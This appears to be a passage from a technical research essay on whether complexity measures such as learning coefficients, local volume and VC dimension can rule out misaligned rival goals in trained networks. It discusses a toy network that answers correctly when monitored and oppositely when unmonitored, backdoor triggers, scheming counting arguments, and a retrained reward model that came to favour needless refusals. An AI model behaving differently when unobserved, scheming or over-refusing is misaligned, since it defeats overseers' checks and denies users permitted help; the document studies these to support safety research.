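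This is the most direct support for the pointer argument, although an instruction in plain view is hardly a hidden goal.

Fine-tuning seems to act less like switching a pointer from one persona to another than the persona explanation implies. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on insecure code and several kinds of harmful advice. For each test prompt, they measured the distance between its representation in the original model and those of the training data. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil on prompts further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to be evil showed no such trend.

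They also did not find a single direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt did find a partly shared direction. When they added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the model the direction came from, 2.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1 per cent for random directions. This effect is small, and in another experiment, steering a model away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to about 50 per cent.

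An objective like "do harm" therefore predicts the behaviour of these fine-tuned models well near the training data and poorly far from it. As the pointer argument predicts, some rival goals take few bits to reach, but that doesn't mean 20 bits are enough to turn every concept in the network into a consistent goal.

All these experiments also show what someone can induce rather than what ordinary training produces, because the researchers chose the harmful data or wrote the instruction, and reported the changes that worked. Since a small change can turn an aligned network into a misaligned one, a bound on description length can't be used to distinguish them. But the existence of such a change is little evidence of how often training produces it.

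### Do goals have descriptions of their own?

In the pointer argument, a network is a store of knowledge plus a place that holds the objective, often called a goal slot. Nora Belrose, who helped develop the local-volume estimator, and Quintin Pope reject this picture, which they call goal realism, the view that a goal is an object inside the network that causes its behaviour. On their alternative, goal reductionism, talk about a network's goals is only a convenient summary of what it does.

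They argue that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separate reusable modules, so a general planner with an interchangeable goal would be an inefficient design. They also argue that learning algorithms act on behaviour, raising the probability of some outputs and lowering the probability of others, so an inner goal that made no difference to behaviour would be irrelevant to training.

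If Belrose and Pope are right, no particular bits of a network's description hold its goal, so we can't count how many bits the goal takes. We would have to count behaviours to determine whether a short description rules out rival goals.

Critics reply that evolution also optimises whole organisms, yet it produced highly modular ones. They add that reductionism doesn't require defining goals by behaviour, since one could equally reduce a goal to some mechanism in the network. They also argue that some changes to a human brain would surely leave the person just as capable but consistently devoted to something else, even though people don't have a neat goal slot. Finally, they argue that training produces suitable behaviour only in the situations it covers. For example, evolution shaped human desires in conditions where they led to children, but in rich countries today many people with the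 same desires choose to have few or none.

A more technical reply is that a general procedure for solving problems is shorter than a separate solution to every problem, so any preference for short descriptions should favour the general procedure. Such a procedure takes a target as input, and the target would act somewhat like a goal. Defenders of this reply concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of general-purpose search, and at least one of them doubts that it shortens the description in current architectures. The reply also doesn't establish which target the procedure would get. A preference for short descriptions would presumably favour the simplest target that fits the training data, which need not be harmful.

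Carlsmith allows for a middle case, in which a model's goals might be a tangle of local heuristics and patterns of attention that can't be cleanly separated from its abilities. The results on emergent misalignment look more like this than like a single goal stored separately from the model's abilities. The effect depends on the format of the data (rewriting the same content as code about halved it) and on how close the question is to the training examples.

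The dispute matters less for the bound than it first appears to. A rival goal adds little description length if its behaviour can be described briefly to someone who already has the original network, whether or not the network has a goal slot. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, the 13 trained numbers acted on every layer at once, so nobody could point to one place where the new behaviour was stored. Goal reductionism does weaken the claim that *any* concept can be made the target by changing only a pointer, since some objectives might need extensive changes throughout the network. But a safety argument would have to show that the dangerous objectives are among these, and the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

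### A bound on the goal alone

Most of a network's bits describe knowledge and abilities, so one might try to bound only the bits that describe goals. The natural measure is the number of bits needed to specify a network's behaviour to someone who already knows everything the rival networks have in common.

Subtracting one estimate from another won't give this number. If the whole network takes 6.9 billion bits and the estimate is accurate to 1 per cent, the error could be as large as 69 million bits, while an objective might take anything from 20 to a few thousand. The subtraction also needs a lower limit on the bits that abilities take up, which is hard to obtain. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin implies that a consistent formal system can't prove that a particular object's shortest description exceeds a certain fixed length, however complex the object is.

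Describing a change directly is more promising. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, each attempt gives the training process at most one bit of feedback. The word-problem experiments used three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. If the computation is repeatable, someone with the original model, the problems, the training program and its random numbers could reproduce the final model exactly from 90,000 bits of rewards, even if training changed all 7.6 billion weights. Those bits bound what that stage of training could have added, and they are far fewer than any code for the weights would need.

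A 90,000-bit description still leaves 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and some objectives may come from the original model. If that model already contains a million concepts or personas that training could select, 20 of the 90,000 bits would be enough to choose any one of them.

Narrowing the candidates further requires knowing which options were available in the original model and which of them training selected. To learn this, researchers would have to identify the relevant parts of the network and work out what they represent. If they could do this well enough to count the bits in a goal, they could probably identify the goal directly, and the count would be of little use.

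## Goals that differ only outside the training data

Researchers compute N_eff, λ, local volume and most practical codes from inputs drawn from some data distribution, usually the training distribution, because nobody can run a network on every input. Rival goals by definition agree with the intended goal on the training distribution, but differ on inputs that training rarely or never supplied. The fourth premise, that what holds on the training data holds elsewhere, has to cover those inputs.

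### A weight that training never tests

The toy network with two inputs, f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, is a simple example of the difficulty. In training, x₁ is +1 or −1, x₂ is always 0, and the right answer is x₁. The loss is therefore (a − 1)², and λ = 1/2 for every value of b.

Suppose x₂ is a copy of x₁ that reaches the network only when nobody is monitoring it, and the right answer is still x₁. Three networks with a = 1 then behave as follows:

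| b | Output in training | Output when unmonitored | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | x₁ | 1/2 |
| −1 | x₁ | 0 | 1/2 |
| −2 | x₁ | −x₁ | 1/2 |

The third network gives the right answer while its developers watch and the opposite answer when they don't. Because b does not appear in the training loss, the loss has exactly the same shape around all three networks. No quantity computed from that shape can distinguish them, even with a better estimator.

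Training can even leave more goals possible when the coefficient is lower. If the network has ten extra inputs like x₂, all of them 0 in training, λ is still 1/2, but the network's behaviour outside the training data depends on ten free weights. If each weight has 16 distinguishable values, the goal capacity is 40 bits. If training instead varies all ten inputs independently and the right answer doesn't depend on them, zero loss requires all ten weights to be 0, so λ rises to 5.5 and the goal capacity falls to zero.

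Language models train on such varied text that few individual features can stay constant throughout. But a combination of features may never occur even if each one is common. If signals u and v both appear in training but never together, a weight that multiplies the product uv is as unconstrained by the data as b. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, and the training data might lack the one where the stakes are real, nobody is watching and the action can't be reversed.

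### What compression leaves out

Compression has the same limitation. The shortest code that preserves the toy network's training loss encodes a and omits b, so the receiver can set b = 0. The reconstructed network then behaves well when unmonitored, even if the original had b = −2. Good test results from the reconstructed network therefore would not justify approving the original.

Compression can also cause the bad behaviour. If the only available rounding levels are −3, −1, 1 and 3, then a stays at 1, but b = 0 has to be rounded to 1 or −1. At b = −1 the network outputs 0 whenever nobody is monitoring, yet the training loss stays the same. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a related concern about the pruning and quantisation that developers use to fit models onto phones and robots. These techniques give up some performance for lower complexity, which could favour simpler and less well-aligned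 behaviour.

A lossless code avoids the problem because it reproduces b exactly. But the shortest codes for language models aren't lossless, and the generalisation bounds built on them cover only an average over the data distribution.

### Moving along flat directions

The toy example would matter little if nearly all the flat directions in real networks were harmless redundancy, like the one in the network that multiplied its input by a + b. Maddox and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They trained a classifier on 1,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional spiral. The classifier had 2,181 weights, few enough for them to compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian.

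Maddox and colleagues then moved the weights at random within the space of the 500 flattest directions, by about half the length of the whole weight vector, without changing the classifier's label for any point. A step one hundredth as long in the three steepest directions changed the decision boundary substantially. In a linear model with wave-shaped features, moving along undetermined directions left predictions nearly unchanged on both training and test data. They conclude that undetermined directions contain no additional functional information, and therefore treat N_eff as a measure of compression.

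Their theorem is narrower than this conclusion. It covers linear and generalised linear models with more weights than training examples, and it shows only that moving the weights along the undetermined directions leaves the *training* predictions unchanged. They observed the result for test data but did not prove it, and whether it holds depends on the inputs.

A small step v in weight space changes the output at an input x by about g(x) · v, where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If v is along a flat direction, this product is close to zero for every training input. It must then also be close to zero for any new input whose gradient is a linear combination of the training gradients, but it need not be for other inputs. In the toy network, the training gradients are (±1, 0) and an unmonitored input has the gradient (x₁, x₂), so changing b can change the output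 there but not on the training inputs.

Changing a model's weights in a way that leaves its training predictions unchanged can still change its predictions on new data from the same source. Maddox and colleagues demonstrate double descent using a regression with 200 data points. With, say, 1,000 features, nearly all of them pure noise, many directions among the noise weights leave all 200 training predictions exactly unchanged. A step of length 1 in one of these directions still shifts the prediction for a new example by about 1, as much as the target typically varies, because the noise features take new values in that example.

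The Swiss roll is a favourable case because it has only two inputs, both of which vary in training. A thousand points cover the spiral densely, so every test point has close neighbours in the training set. All the experiments in the paper's main text draw their test data from the same source as their training data. They support the view that most flat directions are redundant for inputs like the training inputs, which is useful for predicting test loss. A more relevant experiment for goals would be to move a language model along its flat directions and compare its answers on prompts unlike any used to estimate the curvature.

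### The argument from internal structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more from these measures. In their account, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the course of training, and training builds the network's internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations it uses. They hold that networks with equal training loss generalise differently because these structures differ. If the landscape's geometry reflects the structure, measuring it on training data could help predict behaviour outside that data.

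*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains how the geometry of the loss might reflect a network's internal structure. An algorithm inside a network affects how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Some changes don't affect the algorithm, and changes to other weights can compensate for some that do. Two algorithms may therefore produce the same outputs while the loss around them is flat in different ways.

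Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for the link between structure and generalisation but do not claim to have proved it. The mathematics behind it describes Bayesian learning, in which a probability distribution over weights narrows as data arrive. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies this mathematics to ordinary training by treating the neighbourhood of the trained weights as a "local Bayesian model". According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to gradient-based training is still conjectural.

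The argument is plausible for structures that the network uses on the training data. A network that memorises its examples and one that computes the answers process every training input differently, so the loss may behave differently near each one in parameter space. The argument fails for b, a part of the toy network's structure that controls its behaviour outside the training data but has no effect on the training loss.

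Real rival goals may fall between these cases. A model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as tests has to classify every training input, so the weights that do this are in use during training. If changing those weights slightly made the model misbehave in training, the loss would rise and λ might be higher. But if no training input is close to the classification boundary, small changes won't alter the result, and the loss will look flat along those weights. EleutherAI failed to separate misaligned language models from aligned ones by local volume, which suggests that any such effect on the loss is at least hard to detect.

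### Refined coefficients

In the refined LLC, weight refinement varies only one part of the network, such as an attention head, and freezes the rest at its trained values. Data refinement measures the excess loss on a different dataset.

Weight refinement can distinguish the two original toy networks, which both have λ = 1/2 when all the weights vary. When only b varies, the refined coefficient is still 1/2 for the network that outputs (a + b)x, because the loss rises, but it is 0 for the network that outputs ax₁ + bx₂, because the loss is constant on the training data. This identifies b as a weight that training did not determine. However, a harmless weight that is connected to nothing also has a refined coefficient of 0, and only inputs with a nonzero x₂ would distinguish it from b.

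Suppose we use such inputs, with x₂ equal to +1 or −1 independently of x₁, and measure the squared difference from the trained network's own outputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct ones. If the trained value of b is b*, the excess loss is (a − 1)² + (b − b*)², so λ = 1. We can tell that b affects the new outputs because λ was only 1/2 on the training data. But λ is 1 for both the well-behaved network with b* = 0 and the treacherous one with b* = −2, because it measures how tightly the outputs determine b, not which value b has.

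Someone who has inputs like these can run the network on them and observe its behaviour. In a large model, the refined coefficients could still help locate the parts responsible for that behaviour.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a property of the network would respond to a slight shift in the training data. Wang and Murfet take the idea from physics, where it describes, for example, how a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. The property is called an "observable" and can be any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on a particular dataset. When the data distribution moves from q towards a "probe" distribution q′, the observable's average over weights sampled near the trained network changes. The susceptibility is the rate of that change divided by the sampler's nβ.

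Estimating it doesn't require retraining. A standard identity gives

susceptibility = −Cov(observable, loss on q′ − loss on q),

where the covariance is taken over weights sampled with the original data. Shifting the data towards q′ gives more weight to samples that do well on q′. If those samples also tend to have a high value of the observable, its average rises.

In the toy network, suppose the observable is b and the probe is one unmonitored input with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the correct answer 1. The training loss doesn't constrain b, so the sampled values form a bell curve around b* with standard deviation r, the radius set by the localisation. The susceptibility is then −2b*r², which is 0 for the well-behaved network and 4r² for the network with b* = −2. The positive sign means that adding this example to the training data would push b up towards 0. Susceptibilities can therefore distinguish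 networks that have the same λ. But if every probe has x₂ = 0, the susceptibility is 0 for any value of b*.

Wang and Murfet also work backwards from a desired change in the observables to a change in the data that would produce it, a method they call patterning. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each possible change to the data. To first order, a small change dh in the data changes the observables by dμ = χ dh. Given a desired dμ, the pseudo-inverse of χ gives the smallest dh that would produce it.

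The first test used a language model with three million weights. Reweighting the training tokens sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, a mechanism that predicts the rest of a sequence when its beginning recurs.

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is closer to the problem of rival goals. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are balanced, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the rules disagree on ")(". They measured how each training example affects the LLC of each kind of solution, and reweighted the data according to the difference. Retraining on the reweighted data changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

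This result is the best support in these experiments for the argument from structure, because two solutions that made the same predictions on the training data had different geometry there. The comparison still required knowing both rules in advance and having a network that used each one. Someone can learn from the networks' behaviour which one uses which rule only by trying strings like ")(", on which the rules disagree.

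### A reward model with nine billion weights

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger network. The network was a reward model, whose scores guide the training of other models. A reward model should prefer correct answers, but reward models commonly also prefer long and elaborately formatted ones. In open datasets of human preferences, people chose the longer answer 56 to 63 per cent of the time, so "prefer the longer answer" is a rival goal that fits much of the data.

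The test set, RM-Bench, has 1,327 prompts with correct and incorrect answers, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In its Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in its Normal pairs the styles match, and in its Hard pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The two goals come apart on the Hard pairs. The procedure had four steps:

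1. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a standard preference dataset, of which they used 74,508 pairs in the analysis.
2. They sampled weights near the trained model with SGLD and estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs.
3. They chose a target that raised the Easy loss and lowered the other two, then used the pseudo-inverse to calculate a weight for every training pair. About 5 per cent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.
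4. They trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

A second version split the target by subject area, which gave fifteen losses instead of three. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over five training runs.

| Test | Original data | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal pairs | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard pairs | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
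| Easy pairs on harmless questions that sound dangerous | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The original model did worse than guessing on the Hard pairs, and the three-loss target raised its accuracy by 14.2 points. The largest published gain from a comparable method is 13.2 points, on a different model and without retraining. Accuracy can be much higher with more data. A model with eight billion weights, trained using a collection of 40 million preference pairs, reaches 93.5 per cent on the Hard pairs.

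Without new susceptibility estimates, the same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

The fourth row of the table is the most instructive. On questions such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short. The three-loss target fitted both "ignore length" and "prefer short answers", and the new model moved far enough towards the second to favour refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop in accuracy to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. Resetting the weights of these pairs from an average of only 0.27 to 1 removed about two-thirds of the drop and left the gain on Hard pairs intact. The attempt to exclude one rival goal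 had therefore partly installed another, which the researchers could recognise because RM-Bench happened to include a category that exposed it.

The study has other limits, most of which Wang and colleagues point out. They used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The changes were too large for the first-order theory to apply, so they used the theory to choose a direction and found the size by trial and error. The estimates took about 2,000 GPU-hours and, like other SGLD estimates, are of uncertain accuracy. The observables were losses rather than learning coefficients, so the result doesn't support using λ as a bound.

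The main limit of patterning for alignment is that it needs Hard pairs, which are examples where length and correctness conflict. Somebody had noticed the bias towards length and built these examples. Patterning only reweights existing data, so it cannot affect b in the toy network, where every training example has x₂ = 0. For a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, researchers would need convincing examples of real opportunities to misbehave. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) to be harder to specify than style.

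### A guarantee from VC dimension

An older capacity measure, the VC dimension, does support a theorem about rare misbehaviour. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "answer yes above some threshold" have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but given two numbers, they can never answer yes to the smaller and no to the larger.

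Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
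4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which. The defender can see the function's full description and draw further inputs from the distribution.

The theorem states that the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and the VC dimension is large. The defender can therefore be almost certain of winning if ε is far below 1/VC, and can do no better than guess if ε is well above it.

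The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function under suspicion, uses them to predict the label of the input being checked, and repeats this with fresh samples. A sample of this size usually misses every input where f and f* differ, so the predictions reflect f. If most predictions disagree with the function's answer, the defender raises the alarm. For small ε, the proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 × VC × ε.

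Description length can be used in this theorem to bound the VC dimension. Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2ᵈ different functions, so the functions with codes of at most B bits have a VC dimension of at most B. If B were 11,400, the defender would lose less than 0.2 per cent of the time against a function altered on one input in a hundred million. If B were 6.9 billion, limiting the chance of losing to 1 per cent would require ε, the fraction of inputs altered, to be about one in ten trillion. λ can't replace B because it describes one weight setting, whereas the proof requires a limit on every function the attacker could choose.

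The guarantee has demanding conditions, the most important being that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f. Without this condition, the guarantee can fail even for a class with VC dimension 1, such as the functions that output yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs yes only there and an f* that outputs yes only at some other random input. The defender would see no difference between the two cases and could only guess. The trigger must also come from the distribution that the defender samples. If that distribution always has x₂ = 0, the theorem gives no information about b.

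Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where f is a cooperative model and f* is one that cooperates only when it sees signs of training. They say the analogy is flawed because the backdoor's trigger is random, and nothing forces a deceptive model to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. Relearning is also an unsatisfying defence if ordinary learning produced the deception.

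Another strategy in the paper resembles the LLC sampler. It samples functions close to the suspicious one, with a probability that falls exponentially with their disagreement, and checks whether they give the same answer on the current input. This gives the same guarantee up to a logarithmic factor. In the toy network, sampled values of b would produce different outputs on an unmonitored input, showing that training did not determine the answer. The check requires only the input the model is about to act on, not a list of rival goals. EleutherAI tested a similar runtime check using per-prompt volumes, and it did poorly.

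Computation is another obstacle, because the general relearning strategy takes exponential time. Every efficiently learnable class of functions has an efficient defence, but Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that Boolean circuits of polynomial size have none. An attacker can scramble such a circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

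They see more promise in defences that examine how a function reaches its answer. For a decision tree with uniformly random inputs, a defence only needs to check how deep in the tree the answer lies. An answer 40 questions deep applies to only one input in 2⁴⁰, so reaching it is suspicious. They have few other examples. They also note that developers of a real model have its entire training history, which might be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished weights.

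## Which of several equally accurate solutions training favours

A measurement that can't exclude a rival goal might still show that training is unlikely to produce it. A developer could accept a rival that training produces once in a trillion runs. The learning coefficient λ is relevant because, in Bayesian statistics, it largely determines how probable one solution is compared with another.

### Deriving the free energy

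Bayesian learning starts with a prior over the weights. It multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by the probability that setting assigns to the data, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. A setting with an average loss of L nats over n examples assigns the data a probability of exp(−nL).

To find the posterior share of a region around a minimum w*, we add up these products across the region. Settings whose excess loss is far above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and settings below about 1/n contribute almost fully. The sum is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume of weights with excess loss below 1/n. By the volume law, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ) when the multiplicity is 1. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the sum:

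F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n + a constant.

The difference between the free energies of two regions is the logarithm of their posterior odds. Since n grows much faster than log n, the solution with the lower loss always wins eventually, but a simpler solution can stay ahead until then. If the better solution has a loss lower by ΔL and a coefficient higher by Δλ, the lead changes hands when, ignoring the constants,

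n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in the plane, and each output has one, its bias, for a total of 18.

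In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows form a hexagon. The hexagon's only flat direction is rotating the whole figure, so λ = 17/2. The pentagon has three more flat directions, because small changes to the unused arrow and its bias don't affect the output.

| Solution | Flat directions | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
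| Pentagon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, and its λ is 1.5 higher. The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon until n / log n reaches 73, at about n = 445 examples, and the hexagon after that.

The prior delays the switch. Chen and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero as the prior, which penalises the hexagon's larger weights by about 2.75 nats relative to the pentagon. Including this penalty moves the crossing to about n = 601. When they sampled from the posterior at various dataset sizes, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

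This is good evidence that the formula describes Bayesian learning in a small network. But the prediction required an exact λ for both solutions and an estimate of the constant terms. Including those terms raised the predicted crossing by about a third, even with only 18 weights. In a language model, the constants may amount to billions of bits.

### When the losses are equal

Rival goals are solutions with the same training loss, so the first term cancels. The odds in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient are then proportional to n^Δλ. With n = 10⁹ and equal constants, they are:

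| Difference in λ | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 32,000 to 1 |
| 1 | a billion to 1 |
| 10 | 10⁹⁰ to 1 |

An error of 1 in the difference therefore changes the odds a billionfold. To know the odds to within a factor of ten, a researcher would need to know the difference to within about 0.11. Changing the sampler's settings can shift estimates for language models by far more than that.

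The losses must also match very closely. At n = 10⁹, log n is about 20.7, so a total loss 21 nats higher over the billion examples counts against a solution about as much as an extra unit of λ. That is a difference of about 0.00000002 nats per example, which no ordinary evaluation would detect.

Some rival solutions lie in the same flat region, and their relative odds then depend on the prior, not on λ. In the toy network with a weight b that training never tests, the well-behaved solution (b = 0) and the treacherous one (b = −2) have the same λ. If the prior on b is a standard bell curve, weights near b = 0 are e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as weights near b = −2, and more training data of the same kind doesn't change that ratio.

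### Counting schemers

Before such measurements existed, people argued about the odds of scheming by counting the kinds of model that would fit the training data. Carlsmith's report on scheming sets out two versions of this argument. In the strict version, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, whereas almost any long-term goal can give a schemer a reason to do well. More schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training data, so we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways of being a high-performing schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless something about training makes it unlikely.

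Belrose and Pope answered in 2024 with a parody about overfitting. A network that generalises has to behave in a specific way on new data, while one that overfits can do almost anything, so more functions overfit than generalise. For example, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort a thousand new images into ten classes, and only one is entirely right. The parody concludes that we should expect training to produce overfitted networks. Yet trained classifiers usually do well on new images, so the reasoning must be flawed. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely.

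Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody is wrong to count every function equally, because training is more likely to produce some functions than others. A counting argument needs a stated measure, such as the share of weight space that each function occupies or a prior that favours short descriptions. With a measure like that, a few generalising functions can outweigh a vast number of overfitted ones, and the argument correctly implies that image classifiers generalise.

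Hubinger's reply seems right, but it doesn't establish the original conclusion. It turns the counting argument into an empirical claim about how much weight schemers have under the correct measure, and neither version of the argument includes a measurement of that weight. The parody refutes uniform counting over functions but leaves open whether schemers would outweigh the alternatives in a weighted count.

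### Volume as the measure

The posterior is an obvious candidate for the measure because it assigns a definite probability to every region of weight space. The total probability of schemers then depends on both how many there are and the size of each one's region.

Suppose n is 10⁹ and there are one aligned solution and a million schemers with different goals, all with the same loss and the same constants. If each schemer's λ is higher than the aligned solution's by 1, each has a billionth of the aligned solution's weight, and the million together have a thousandth of it. If the difference is only 1/2, the schemers together outweigh the aligned solution by 32 to 1.

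The large number of possible goals may also be no reason to expect schemers, because the extra bits needed to specify each goal offset it. If specifying one of a million goals takes 20 extra bits, each of those schemers has about a millionth of the volume it would have if its goal took no extra bits to specify. Together, the million schemers have about as much volume as one schemer whose goal took no extra bits.

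A real comparison would require an aligned and a misaligned network of the same architecture whose losses on the same training data agreed to about eight decimal places. Researchers would need to know both coefficients to within about 0.1 and both constants to within a few bits, but measured local volumes can be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude. They would also have to account for other solutions of each kind, since the two networks measured might not be typical. Nobody has come close to doing this for a language model, though researchers have compared simpler competing solutions.

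### Memorising and generalising

In grokking, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data but differ in accuracy on new examples from the same task. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the local learning coefficients of both solutions.

The task is to add two numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The network has one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares its input. Cullen and colleagues explain grokking by arguing that the memorising solution has the higher λ, so the posterior gives more probability to the generalising one. The table applies their formulas to the network in their main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024.

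| Solution | Formula for λ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper limit | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The formulas give the opposite order, with the generalising value about three times the highest possible memorising value of 27,136. Cullen and colleagues note that their generalising formula gives a reference value for a typical solution, and that a solution which effectively uses fewer neurons would have a lower coefficient. The trained network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons to get below 27,136, and at most 35 to be sure of having a lower coefficient than every memorising solution.

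The formula for the memorising solution lets only the second layer vary, while the formula for the generalising solution lets both layers vary. So we can't tell from these formulas which solution has the lower coefficient when all the weights are free.

The measurements support the explanation better than the formulas do. Over 100 training runs, accuracy on the training data quickly reached its maximum. The LLC, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples climbed. DeMoss and colleagues found the same rise and fall in compressed size on a similar task, so a shared upward trend can't explain why the two measures agree here.

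Like the LLC, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is much easier to estimate, peaked before the transition and then fell. The two measures diverged only after the network had learned the task, when the LLC kept falling but the sum of the eigenvalues rose.

A low coefficient might also favour a particular method of calculation. Trained networks often solve modular addition using waves of a few frequencies. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the smallest λ works this way, with each active neuron using a single frequency. The question is open even for addition modulo 5 with nine hidden neurons.

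### Two rules for brackets

The bracket experiment by Wang and Murfet is a closer analogue of rival goals, because its two rules, proper nesting and equal counts, agree on every input of the kind that training supplies. To control which rule a network learned, Wang and Murfet first measured how individual training strings affected the estimated LLC of 30 networks, some of which used one rule and some the other. Two kinds of string stood out, and they added more of each to the training data in separate experiments:

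- **Almost nested** strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them raised the LLC of networks that checked nesting and barely changed it for networks that counted.
- **Almost equal** strings have two brackets too many of one type and, for much of their length, more closing than opening brackets. Wang and Murfet expected these to raise the LLC of the counting networks. Instead the LLC fell for both kinds, and it fell further for the networks that checked nesting.

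They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on strings such as "))((", for which the rules give different answers. A network scores 1 if it checks nesting and 0 if it counts.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the direction that the difference in LLC implies. With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Both changes used only strings that the two rules classify identically, which makes this the strongest experimental evidence that λ is connected with which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns.

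A simpler explanation, though, is that each kind of string directly rewards one of the two rules. An almost nested string is wrong only because its brackets don't balance at the end, so it rewards counting. An almost equal string nearly passes the count but often breaks the nesting rule early, so it rewards checking the order. Researchers might have chosen the same strings without knowing about the LLC. To separate the two explanations, they would need strings that change the LLC gap in one direction while seeming to teach the other rule.

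The mixed results on the original data are also hard to reconcile with the formula. If n were 10,000 and the coefficients differed by 1, the posterior odds would be 10,000 to 1, and nearly every network would learn the same rule. A mixture suggests that the two free energies were almost equal or that training doesn't draw networks from the posterior. Wang and Murfet report that the proportions in the study that introduced the task depended on the architecture, regularisation and random starting weights.

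### The cheese and the corner

In reinforcement learning, we can compare policies that we would naturally describe as having different goals. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues replace data points with training episodes and the loss with regret, which is the highest achievable average reward minus the policy's average reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, the free energy is again n times the regret plus λ log n, to leading order.

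One of these conditions is that no possible episode does better than the best policy's average from the same starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent the best policy. It fails in a lottery, because a winning ticket does better than the average.

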